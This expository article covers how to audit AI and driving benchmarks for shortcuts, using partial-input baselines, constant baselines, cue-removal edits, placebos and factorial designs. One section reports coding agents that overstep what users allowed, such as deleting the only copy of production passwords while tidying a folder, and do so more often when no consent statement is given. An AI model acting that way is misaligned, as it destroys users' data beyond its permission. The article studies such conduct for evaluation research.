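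The models given only the region reproduced it almost exactly in their answers, so they weren't ignoring it. They still did no better than a rule that gives the same answer for every picture.

Sattigeri's check for a giveaway is easy to copy because it only requires listing every category in the set and seeing whether all the parts in it have the same gold action. For these 19 objects they did, so a lookup table with five entries would get every item right without a picture. Given the part's category, GPT-5 got 13 items right with the pictures and 17 without them. GPT-4o mini dropped from 14 to 11 without the pictures, and from 16 to 9 when it also had the region, so it may have been using the pictures. Similar tests include driving planners that use no camera and filters for medical image questions that a model can answer without the image.

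The sample is tiny, with each of the 19 objects worth more than five percentage points, and Sattigeri ran each prompt only once. A guesser with a 53% chance on each object would get 13 or more right, a score of at least 0.68, about one time in eight. The lookup table is stronger evidence of a cue than the scores are, because it covers all 19 items and doesn't depend on which answers a model gave. It is still unknown whether models would do better with categories on a larger set, where a category might not determine the action.

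*GroundBench* also includes 28 tools for which the correct action is always "grasp". Always answering "grasp" scores 100% on these tools, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can choose actions, and Sattigeri draws no conclusion about choosing actions from it. Similarly, the earlier evaluation's tolerance for locating parts was so loose that a constant answer that ignored the picture counted as correct 92.9% of the time.

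### How the metric and the split change the result

The same baseline can look excellent or worthless depending on the metric. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines datasets for testing guards, programs that approve or block an AI agent's actions. In one dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe, so a rule that calls every step unsafe gets an F1 of .836.

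F1 combines precision, the share of flagged steps that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe steps that the rule flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rule that flags every step as unsafe has a precision of 525/731, or .718, and a recall of 1, so its F1 is .836. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on unsafe steps and the accuracy on safe steps. The rule gets all the unsafe steps right and all the safe ones wrong, so its balanced accuracy is .500, the same as tossing a coin. F1 doesn't count safe steps that are correctly approved, so a rule that flags everything scores high when most steps are unsafe. An F1 of .85 on this set would be .014 higher than the rule's.

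The score also depends on how an auditor splits the data. In AgentDojo-Traj, a set of 1,220 steps from four domains, 40 of the 51 tool names always have the same label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that gives each tool its most common label in the training data. The table's F1 was .901 when the training and test data both contained steps from every domain, but .495 when they held out one whole domain at a time.

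Unfamiliar tool names account for most of the missing score. Only 17.3% of the held-out steps used a tool name that had appeared in the training data. The table labeled all the others "safe" by default, so it missed all 209 unsafe steps among them. On the steps with familiar names, its F1 was high (.797) only because two thirds of those steps were unsafe. Its balanced accuracy on them was .508, barely above chance.

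Even if the table's accuracy collapses on unseen domains, tool names still predict the labels within the dataset, and a guard trained on similar steps could exploit that. The held-out domains show only that this table doesn't help with unfamiliar tools. An auditor should report both splits and say which one is closer to the conditions in which people will use the model.

A metadata field can be an action cue only if the model receives it. In AgentHarm-Traj, the subset that a step came from determines all 731 labels, but a guard doesn't necessarily receive that information.

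### An agent that does nothing

For agents, the natural constant baseline is to take no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this on tau-bench, where an agent handles customer requests using a company's tools and database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks were deliberately impossible.

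The problem is partly the grader, which gives an agent that did nothing the same credit as one that checked the fare rules and correctly left the ticket alone. It is also the mix of tasks, because so many have the same correct outcome. Without the do-nothing baseline, a reader would have no reason to suspect that 35% was a poor score.

Always giving the same answer can also work well for finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures on tau-bench have a decisive step that replaying the run can confirm. In the rest, the labelled step is set by convention and is usually the point where the agent gave up. Where few failures have a real decisive step, always choosing the last step is almost always right. When the researchers scored only the failures with a confirmed step, the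 accuracy of fixed-position rules fell to near chance.

### Whether the model uses the cue

A set can leak the answer even when partial-input scores are low. Suppose the gold action is "ask" whenever Priya's message and her calendar write the date in the same format, and "cancel" whenever the formats differ. Neither the message nor the calendar would predict the action alone, but a model with the whole item could get every answer right by comparing formats. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated this on SNLI by planting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Only the pair identified the answer, so no baseline that used a single part could detect the leak.

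A high score from part of an item shows only that a shortcut is available. Evidence is mixed on whether models given the whole item use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took language-inference items that a partial-input baseline had solved and edited the hidden context so that a different answer became correct. Models trained on whole items could still use the context, even when the rest of the item pointed strongly to the old answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on cues from part of the item, depending on the task and the data.

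Comparing scores with and without the question gives at most a hint about which cues a model uses. In the 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues, models did much better with the question on ARC and MMLU, so the options alone can't account for their full scores. On a harder graduate-level set, a few models that answered without first reasoning scored about the same either way. Those models may have relied on the options in both conditions, or the questions may have been too hard to help them. To find out whether a model uses a particular cue, the auditor needs to remove that cue.

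## Driving benchmarks that could be solved without seeing the road

In 2023, researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu ran a partial-input test on planners, the programs that decide where a self-driving car should go over the next few seconds. They withheld all data from the cameras and other sensors that detect the road, and still matched the best published scores using only the remaining inputs. Other groups then worked out why, built new benchmarks, and ran partial-input tests on those too.

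The original benchmark used nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short recorded drives, mostly in Boston and Singapore. Tests on it are *open-loop*, meaning that the planner never controls the car. The planner proposes a path for the next three seconds, and a program compares it with the path the human driver took. Even if the proposed path runs into a wall, the next item starts from where the human driver was.

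The usual measure is *L2 error*, the straight-line distance between the planned position and the real one at the same moment. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the planner predicts that it will continue at that speed. The human driver instead slows gently, by 0.2 metres per second each second.

| Time | Planned position | Human's position | L2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10.0 m | 9.9 m | 0.1 m |
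| 2 seconds | 20.0 m | 19.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 seconds | 30.0 m | 29.1 m | 0.9 m |

The mean error is 0.47 m, which is good for a rule that uses no information about the road. The scoring program that the Baidu team used averages all the half-second points up to each time, which would lower the mean error to about 0.21 m. The error would be the same if the human driver had been slowing for a pedestrian, when an error of 0.9 m might matter a great deal.

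### A planner with 21 numbers

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) described the Baidu experiment. A small network, AD-MLP, received 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a navigation command (left, straight or right). It received no camera images or data from lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The researchers added the inputs one group at a time and compared the results with those of VAD, a leading planner that had the same information plus camera images.

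| Planner and inputs | Average L2 error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP, past path only | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| + acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| + velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| + navigation command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD, all of these and cameras | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

AD-MLP's error was about 20% lower than VAD's. VAD had fewer collisions, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also crude, because it divided the road into half-metre squares. It counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

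The navigation command is an action cue by the decision-time test. It came from a script rather than a route planner. The script looked up where the human driver was three seconds later and set the command to "left" or "right" if the car had moved more than two metres to that side, so the planner being tested received a coarse summary of the answer. The command wasn't the main reason for AD-MLP's success, though, because VAD had it too, and AD-MLP still scored 0.35 m without it.

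Zhai and colleagues didn't propose that anybody should drive this way, and called their model an "impractical toy". Their complaint was about the benchmark.

### What happens when the cameras go blank

AD-MLP showed that a planner could do well on nuScenes without cameras, but it did not show whether planners with cameras ignored them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, where "ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and turning. They first removed the past path from AD-MLP's inputs, because a human driver had produced it and a planner in charge of the car would not have it. The reduced network, Ego-MLP, had an average error of 0.35 m.

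They then gave VAD blank images. Its ability to detect objects and map the road fell to zero, but its planned paths hardly changed. They repeated the test on a version of VAD without ego status. The last column shows how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road, a measure Li and colleagues introduced.

| What VAD received | Average L2 error | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
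| Cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank images and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Cameras, no ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Blank images, no ego status | 4.33 m | 7.63% | 3.81% |

(The collision rates are higher than in the Baidu table partly because Li and colleagues counted a path as a collision if it hit anything at any point.)

Removing camera input increased VAD's error by 0.09 m when the model received ego status, which includes the car's speed, and by 3.08 m when it didn't. The images therefore contained useful information, but VAD made little use of it when ego status was available.

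Li and colleagues also changed the speed given to VAD while keeping the images the same. Halving it raised the error from 0.37 m to 3.19 m. They treat this sensitivity as a safety risk, which is a bit harsh, since a car that really was going half as fast should plan a shorter path. The experiment still confirms that speed affected the plan far more than anything in the images did.

Most of the explanation is that the car is driving straight ahead in 87% of the nuScenes evaluation samples. A rule that continued at the current speed had an error of 0.83 m, lower than that of VAD and UniAD, another well-known camera-based planner, when neither was given ego status.

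Measuring how often planners crossed the road edge changed the ranking. The carry-straight-on rule crossed it in 8.62% of cases, Ego-MLP in 2.93%, VAD in 2.47% and UniAD in 1.59%. Planners that could see the road stayed on it more often, a difference that didn't show up in L2 error.

L2 error could also mislead developers about what to build. When Li and colleagues also trained their own simple camera-based planner to recognise road maps, its L2 error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m and its collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%. On these older measures alone, they should have dropped map recognition. But road-edge crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, and collisions on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, although turns were too rare to affect the average much.

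The new measure is also flawed, because a planner can score well by barely moving. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay roughly where it was and crossed the edge in only 1.23% of cases, a lower rate than any planner in the main comparison.

### Is a car's own speed a cue?

Every real car has a speedometer, and a planner that didn't use it would be a bad one. Li and colleagues say they don't oppose using ego status, which includes the car's speed. Speed easily passes the timing half of the decision-time test because it is available when the planner has to act. The dispute is about the other half, which depends on what the score is for.

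Speed is excellent evidence of where a human-driven car will be in three seconds, so for that prediction alone, AD-MLP is a good model that needs little compute. But researchers were using nuScenes scores to argue that better perception led to better planning, and to compare designs for combining the two. A score that barely changes when the camera images are blanked out can't support either use. Li and colleagues conclude that planners using ego status shouldn't be compared with each other on these measures, because the rest of the design hardly affects the result.

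Leaving ego status, such as the car's speed, out of the planning stage does not fully remove it from UniAD or VAD. Both build their picture of the surroundings with a component called BEVFormer, which also takes in ego status. When Li and colleagues removed it there too, UniAD's error rose from 0.66 m to 1.03 m and VAD's from 0.72 m to 1.25 m. An auditor who relied on the description of the planning stage would have wrongly classed the earlier versions as planners without ego status.

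Results from a later benchmark, *DriveE2E* (2025), partly support open-loop testing. On its more varied drives, AD-MLP's average error was 8.36 m, against 0.89 m for VAD and 1.08 m for UniAD. So the nuScenes result came from the choice of drives as well as the measure, and a camera-free planner can fail even on L2 error when the drives are harder.

That doesn't make L2 error a good way to rank planners that do have cameras. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the published L2 errors of seven planners with how well they drove in a simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean a lower error always went with better driving. With seven planners, a correlation that weak could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

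### Removing the easy scenes and changing the score

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) changed the drives, the score and the navigation command in *NAVSIM*. They started from a large set of recorded drives and deleted every scene in which a car holding its speed and direction scored above 0.8 out of 1. They also deleted scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, since those probably had annotation errors or no acceptable solution. They took the navigation command from the lane map instead of the human driver's future path, which removed the leak.

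NAVSIM asks the planner for a four-second path and simulates the car following it, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Each path gets this score:

score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A path that leaves the road scores zero however close it is to the human's. If a path has no faults but makes only 80% of the possible progress, it scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92, even if the human went a different way.

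Filtering lowered the constant-speed rule's score from 79% to 22%, while the human drivers' score rose from 91% to 95%. As with the cleaned TruthfulQA, the rule's drop isn't independent evidence, since the filter was built around that rule. A better check is a small network that played no part in the filtering and receives ego status and the command but no sensor data. It scored 65.6%, while the four planners with sensors scored between 83.4% and 84.0%. One of them, TransFuser, lost only about two points when retrained without speed and acceleration.

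*Bench2Drive* (Jia et al., 2024) instead tests planners in closed loop. The planner drives a car in the CARLA simulator, other road users react to it, and its mistakes accumulate. The benchmark's 220 short routes cover 44 kinds of difficult situation, such as a car cutting in. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence, so a car that finishes 80% of a route and hits one vehicle (a factor of 0.6) gets 48 out of 100.

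AD-MLP completed no route without a fault, and its driving score was 18.1 in a comparison published in *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026).

The two new benchmarks also rank planners in a fairly similar order. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores across eight planners. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang's team attributes the difference to SafeDrive's caution, which carries only a light penalty on NAVSIM.

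### Driving from memory

By 2026 the best planners were scoring about 93% on NAVSIM, close to the human drivers' 95%. Löwens and colleagues at Bosch asked how much of that score came from reacting to traffic. Blanking the cameras would have hidden the road as well as the traffic, so they replaced the camera images with memories of the same place.

They began with DrivoR, a planner that condenses its camera images into a small set of numerical features. They stored the features from the training drives with the car's position. At test time, their modified planner looked up as many as ten training drives within 20 metres and used their features instead of the current ones. Most of these features were recorded several weeks before or after the test drive. They could show where the lanes and crossings were and whether the place tended to be busy, but not whether the light was red or a car had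 stopped ahead.

NAVSIM v2 adds reactive traffic and a second stage that starts from slightly different positions, and its scores are much lower overall.

| What the planner received | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| Ego status and a detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 | not tested |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
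| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |

Memories recovered 88% of the benefit of cameras on the first version of NAVSIM and 91% on the second, but only 47% on Bench2Drive.

The small network that the NAVSIM team used as its check scored about 66 with ego status alone, while DrivoR scored 72.9 without cameras. A partial-input baseline that uses a weak model can therefore understate how well a benchmark can be solved without the missing input.

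Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes where a planner stopped at a red light it couldn't see. In most of them, the car was already braking when the test began because the human driver had seen the light. The planner received the falling speed and, with its memory of a crossing ahead, continued to brake until the test ended four seconds later. Speed is a legitimate input, but here it also contains part of the human's decision, a hint that a car driving itself would not have had.

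The rest of the memory-based planner's success came from slowing down in places that were usually busy, which avoided collisions while only slightly reducing its progress.

Neither trick worked well on Bench2Drive, where every route starts with the car standing still and the drives are much longer. On routes involving pedestrians and cyclists, the planner scored 28.2 with memories and 64.5 with cameras. It did complete all five routes in which a car merges from a slip road, by always slowing down before the merge.

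Closed-loop testing isn't enough by itself to prevent this. HUGSIM is another closed-loop simulator, with episodes of up to 56 seconds, and the planner scored 32.2 there with memories and 36.4 with cameras. HUGSIM's 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight. In tests where the simulator RealEngine inserted vehicles that were not in the original recording, the planner scored 28.1 with memories and 53.8 with cameras. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 21 such tests, but Löwens and colleagues reasonably recommend that new benchmarks include situations like these.

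One alternative explanation is that planners had memorised the test locations during training. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) noted that planners tested on Bench2Drive have seen its towns in training. Löwens and colleagues retrained the camera-based DrivoR without Pittsburgh and tested it there, using NAVSIM v2. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. Leaving two Bench2Drive towns out of training in the same way made almost no difference.

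The memory experiment shows that a planner can score well on NAVSIM by working from memories, but it doesn't show that the leading planners do this. Löwens and colleagues trained their planner to work from memories, whereas Li and colleagues blanked the cameras of a finished planner. DrivoR with working cameras may well respond to traffic, but doing so can add only 2.6 points to its NAVSIM score.

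### A rule that steers towards the next waypoint

Bench2Drive also has a shortcut, because its test software gives each planner a target point further along the route. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards that point. On a ten-route subset that developers commonly use, the rule scored 48.57, compared with 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD.

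Part of UniAD's score came from the same target point. Bench2Drive's default controller turns the paths planned by UniAD and VAD into steering. Under some conditions, the controller ignores the planner's direction and steers toward the target point instead, in some scenarios for more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned this off, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and VAD's stayed at 52.49. The leak in the controller had greatly raised UniAD's score but not VAD's, which made the two planners look equally good.

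The comparison covers only ten routes and two old planners, UniAD and VAD. The rule completed two routes without a fault, while each planner completed three. On all 220 routes, the best sensor-based planner that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested scored 94.47. Following the route at a constant speed is very unlikely to explain that score.

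## Removing the cue and testing again

A partial-input baseline can't show whether a model relies on a cue, but taking the cue away can, as it did when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned off the leak in Bench2Drive's controller. For a set of written items, cue removal has five steps:

1. For each item, write a second version that lacks the suspected cue and is otherwise identical.
2. Ask people who know the job to choose an action for each version, without telling them what the edit was for. Nobody should see both versions of the same item. Drop any pair in which the gold action changes.
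3. Write a placebo version, which changes about as much text but leaves the cue alone.
4. Run every version several times and interleave the runs, so that an update to the model or a server problem affects all versions equally.
5. Compare each item with its own edited versions, and count the answers that changed in each direction.

For Priya's item, the edit deletes the sentence about her not having made clear which meeting she means. Suppose the item also mentioned that she was working from home that day. Deleting that sentence instead would be a placebo edit. If the model switches from asking to cancelling only when the first sentence goes, it was relying on the giveaway. If it switches in both cases, it may be reacting to any change in the text. (The auditor should also decide beforehand whether to delete a cue or put a neutral placeholder in its place.)

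The placebo and the repeated runs matter because answers can change a lot when nothing relevant has changed. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios much like Priya's, in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, for example with the options in a different order. Each model's largest change in how often it chose to act ranged from 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. So if GPT-OSS-20B acted 30 points less often after an auditor removed a cue, the removal might not be the cause. Even with an identical prompt, models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 52.6% to 93.6% of the scenarios.

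Pairs are also easy to get wrong. Pochampally wrote 24 pairs that were supposed to differ only in how much was at stake or whether the action could be undone. A later review found that 13 of them also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Raising the stakes made GPT-5.6 Sol act 41.7 points less often on the full set, but only 12 points less often on the remaining pairs. For Claude Opus 4.8, the effect grew from 65 points to 100. The new figures are rough because few clean pairs were left, but they show that flawed pairs can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one.

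The blind check on the gold action catches a different mistake, which is to assume that the right answer becomes "ask" once the user's request is removed. In 12 of the pairs, the proposed action stayed the same but the user no longer asked for it. In one, the user wanted a review of tomorrow's calendar conflicts, and the assistant was about to move a meeting. All ten models acted far less often in these versions, but in 8 of the 12, at least two of the three human annotators still thought the assistant should act.

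### Three questions that need separate evidence

An auditor who suspects a cue has three things to find out:

- Does the cue predict the gold action?
- Do the model's answers agree with the cue?
- Does the model's answer change when only the cue changes?

Partial-input baselines test whether a cue predicts the gold action. To measure agreement, the auditor compares the model's answers with the action the cue points to, ideally on items where that action is wrong. Agreement proves little by itself, because a model that solved every calendar item properly would also agree with any cue that predicted the gold action. To show that the cue affects the answer, the auditor has to edit the cue and test the model again.

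Pochampally showed that a policy can agree well with the labels while ignoring most of what should matter, using a rule that looks for certain words. The rule's decision is to request information if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing facts, to ask for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise to act. It agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, while always giving the same answer would have reached 47.7% at best. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in 46% to 71%. Pochampally wrote the rule after looking at the scenarios, so 69.1% isn't a fair baseline score.

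### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for all three kinds of evidence in one benchmark. Failure attribution means finding the step where an AI agent's run went wrong, and developers often give this job to a language model, called a judge. The benchmark, Who&When Pro, includes 311 logs of 30-step runs by ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game. The benchmark's builders caused one error in each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and the judge has to name that step.

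The intended evidence is a conflict between steps. In one log, the agent notes at step 7 that a drawer is empty and the book isn't there, but at step 8 it says the book has been accounted for and sets off to put it on the sofa.

Two cues made this comparison unnecessary. The first was in the faulty step's own text, and a simple classifier that scored each step separately could use it to pick the faulty one in all 311 logs. The second came from how the builders inserted the errors. After the faulty step, the logs recorded the agent's actions but not its reasoning, so the faulty step was the last one with reasoning in 310 of the 311 logs.

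The judges' answers agreed with these cues more than half the time, as any reasonably good judge's would. To find out whether the judges were using them, Xu and Gao edited the logs:

| Version of the log | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| All reasoning removed | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| Stock sentence added after the error | 61.1% | 54.7% | 60.8% |
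| Task-related reasoning added after the error | 54.7% | 48.2% | not run |

Both kinds of added text filled the empty reasoning fields, which moved the end of the reasoning to step 30 without moving the error. In the original logs, the three judges gave 536 correct answers that named the last step with reasoning. Adding the stock sentence moved only one of those answers to step 30, so these judges weren't finding the error by looking for where the reasoning stopped.

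Xu and Gao trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, as judges on the benchmark's labels and tested them on tasks left out of training. The trained judges scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added task-related reasoning after the error, the smaller model's score fell by 98 and 99 points in its two training runs, and the larger model's fell by 36 and 31. Before training, the same text had lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points.

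A placebo edit supports the explanation that the trained models depended on where the reasoning ended. In one training run of each model, the researchers put the stock sentence before the error instead of after it, which left the end of the reasoning in the same place. Neither model lost accuracy. When the same sentence came after the error, the smaller model lost 59 points and the larger one lost 1.3, so the larger model's dependence appears mainly with the task-related text.

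At most 8.4% of the trained models' answers moved to step 30, where the cue now pointed. Most of the other changed answers moved to various late steps. An auditor who counted only the answers that followed the cue would have concluded that neither model relied on it, so the fall in accuracy is worth measuring too.

### Was the removed text a cue or evidence?

Removing all the reasoning had the largest effect on the untrained judges, cutting their accuracy by 42 to 46 points. Because the deletion removed the claims a judge has to check along with the telltale wording, that drop should not be called inflation. Without the agent's statement that the book has been accounted for, for example, a judge has nothing to compare with the empty drawer. An edit counts as cue removal only if the faulty step can still be identified. An auditor could test this by asking people to find the error in the stripped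 logs.

Rewording is a more careful edit. Xu and Gao had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrite the reasoning at the faulty step without seeing the label or the rest of the log. As a placebo, the model rewrote the reasoning at the preceding step instead. They ran two of the three judges on the 285 logs whose error came after the first step.

| Version of the log | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Step-by-step classifier |
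|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Faulty step reworded | 62.5% | 58.9% | 95.8% |
| Previous step reworded (placebo) | 59.3% | 58.2% | 98.9% |

None of the changes in the judges' accuracy was larger than chance could explain, but individual verdicts changed fairly often. With the faulty step reworded, GPT-4.1 went from right to wrong on 12 logs and from wrong to right on 16. With the placebo, the counts were similar, at 15 and 10, so the changes are not good evidence that GPT-4.1 was reacting to the wording.

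The classifier's column explains why this result doesn't clear the judges. It still picked the faulty step in 273 of the 285 reworded logs, without any retraining, so most of what gave the step away had survived. The test does show that the judges didn't depend on exact phrases. They may still have relied on the claims, which the rewording deliberately kept. (People who reviewed 60 of the rewritten passages found 56 equivalent in meaning and 4 slightly different.)

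Some of those claims are suspicious even without looking at any other step. In one log, the agent had to find a cellphone and argued that a CD would do, since both are small handheld media devices. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish mistakes any careful reader would notice from traces of how the builders inserted the errors.

A developer fixing an agent would have access to its reasoning, so the text passes the timing half of the decision-time test. Whether the text is a cue depends on what the score is supposed to show. Noticing an absurd sentence is a good way to find faulty steps, but it lets a judge find them without checking steps against each other. The text is therefore a cue if the score is supposed to show that the judge does this checking.

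The judges made surprisingly poor use of the most obvious cue. In 53 logs, the error was that the agent had got stuck in a loop, and in 46 of these its reasoning at the faulty step began with "Repetitive loop". GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 8 of the 53 logs, compared with 175 of the other 257 that had reasoning at that step. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 10 of the 53 and 168 of the 257. An auditor who saw the phrase in the logs could therefore have wrongly assumed that the judges were exploiting it.

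### Crossing the cue with the evidence

When a cue and the evidence tend to appear together, an auditor can vary them separately using a factorial design. With one cue and one piece of evidence, this design requires four versions of each item: both present, both absent, only the cue present, and only the evidence present.

Pochampally tested risky-sounding words this way. In ordinary requests, "permanently delete" usually refers to something that matters, so a cautious answer could be a response to the phrase or to the situation. One family of four scenarios paired both "permanently delete" and "remove" with a disposable cache file and with a file called "thesis_final.docx". There were six such families, and ten models judged each scenario five times. The figures below are average changes, in percentage points, in how often the models acted.

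| Family | Risky-sounding word | Consequential context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar change | 5 | −33 | 10 |
| Code change | 6 | −94 | 12 |
| Email | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| File clean-up | 2 | −28 | −4 |
| Purchase | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Social media post | 7 | −11 | 14 |

The word column gives the effect of using the risky word, averaged over both contexts. The context column gives the effect of making the action truly consequential, averaged over both wordings. The interaction is the word's effect in the consequential context minus its effect in the harmless one. In the calendar family, a word effect of 5 and an interaction of 10 mean that the risky word had no effect in the harmless context and raised acting by 10 points in the consequential one. The consequential context lowered acting by 38 points with the plain word and 28 with the risky one.

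The word effects are all slightly positive. They would be negative if models had been treating risky words as a signal to ask, so this counts against that shortcut. The results are clearest in the calendar, code and file families, where context mattered several times as much as wording. The email family is of almost no use to an auditor because neither change made a difference, and in the purchase family the two effects were the same size. Each family has only four scenarios, so one odd phrase could account for much of an effect. Averaging over ten models also hides that the word's effect was positive for some and negative for others.

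A comparison that changes several things at once can't isolate the effect of a cue, even if the difference is large. Pochampally also had the models carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools instead of judging a proposed action. Every model paused to ask the user less often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The judging version's menu listed asking for permission as an option, which may have cued the models to ask. But the tool version also hid the proposed action, required a different kind of response and made the models construct the action themselves. Pochampally doesn't claim to know which of these changes caused the drop.

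### Prompts with and without a consent statement

A cue can make an agent look safer than it is. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies programming agents that do more than the user asked. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of production passwords. An agent that deletes the passwords has overstepped, even if it also tidies the folder.

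While building their benchmark, the researchers noticed that when a prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch, the agent no longer had to work out the limits from the situation. They therefore wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, with and without a block headed "Scope of consent", and kept the files and scoring rules identical. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on both versions with three different models.

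| Model running in Claude Code | Overstepped with the statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The GLM-4.6 agent overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios without the statement and in none with it. If the statement made no difference, 13 changes would all go in the same direction about once in 4,000 tries. Someone who tested only the prompts with the statement would have concluded that this agent never oversteps.

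The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Qu and colleagues repeated the MiniMax test without the statement using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%, less than three points above the rate with the statement. In their full benchmark of 500 scenarios, where the prompt style, files and other features also varied, the effect of the consent statement with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. The researchers describe the 76 scenarios as a hand-picked pilot and rely on the larger set for averages, so the 17-point figure is not an estimate of inflation across the whole benchmark.

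Removing the block also made the prompt shorter. A placebo block of the same length, about something harmless such as the project's history, would show whether the agent was responding to the permissions or just to a longer and more formal prompt.

A consent statement is legitimate evidence if the benchmark is meant to test whether agents obey stated limits. Models seem to be good at that. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, their balanced accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%. But if the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can infer unwritten limits, the statement is a cue. Qu and colleagues set out to measure this kind of inference because users rarely list everything that is off-limits.

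### When part of the cue survives

After an edit, the auditor has to check that the cue is gone. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini chose moves in chess endgames and explained them. Other models then tried to infer the chosen move from the position and the explanation. If the explanation names the move, those models can read the answer without inferring anything, so Parfenova masked such cues in four ways that differed in thoroughness or target.

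An automatic check searched 60 explanations for move notation, square names, phrases that put a piece on a square, and mentions of promotion (a pawn reaching the far side and becoming a stronger piece). Three of the four masks each left at least one of these cues in 34 of the 60 explanations (56.7%), while the fourth, "maximal" mask left none. The three rates are identical because those masks all deliberately kept mentions of promotion. Promotion can be a real reason for a move, but in an endgame with one advanced pawn, mentioning it can also reveal the move.

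The leftover wording turned out to make little difference. This is how often two models recovered the chosen move on 50 of the puzzles:

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

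The strict mask is one of the three that kept the promotion wording, and it did no better than the maximal mask. The bottom row works as a positive control. It shows that these models can recover a move when the text gives it away, so their low scores with the masks aren't simply a failure to understand the task. (They often returned no usable move at all, which counted as a failure. Among usable answers, the gap between masked and unmasked text was still very large.)

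GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38% to 40% of its own moves from strictly masked explanations. It may have used hints that the other models missed, or it may have chosen the same move again from the position alone. Parfenova ran the position-only control on Llama and Qwen but not on GPT-4.1-mini, so the result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

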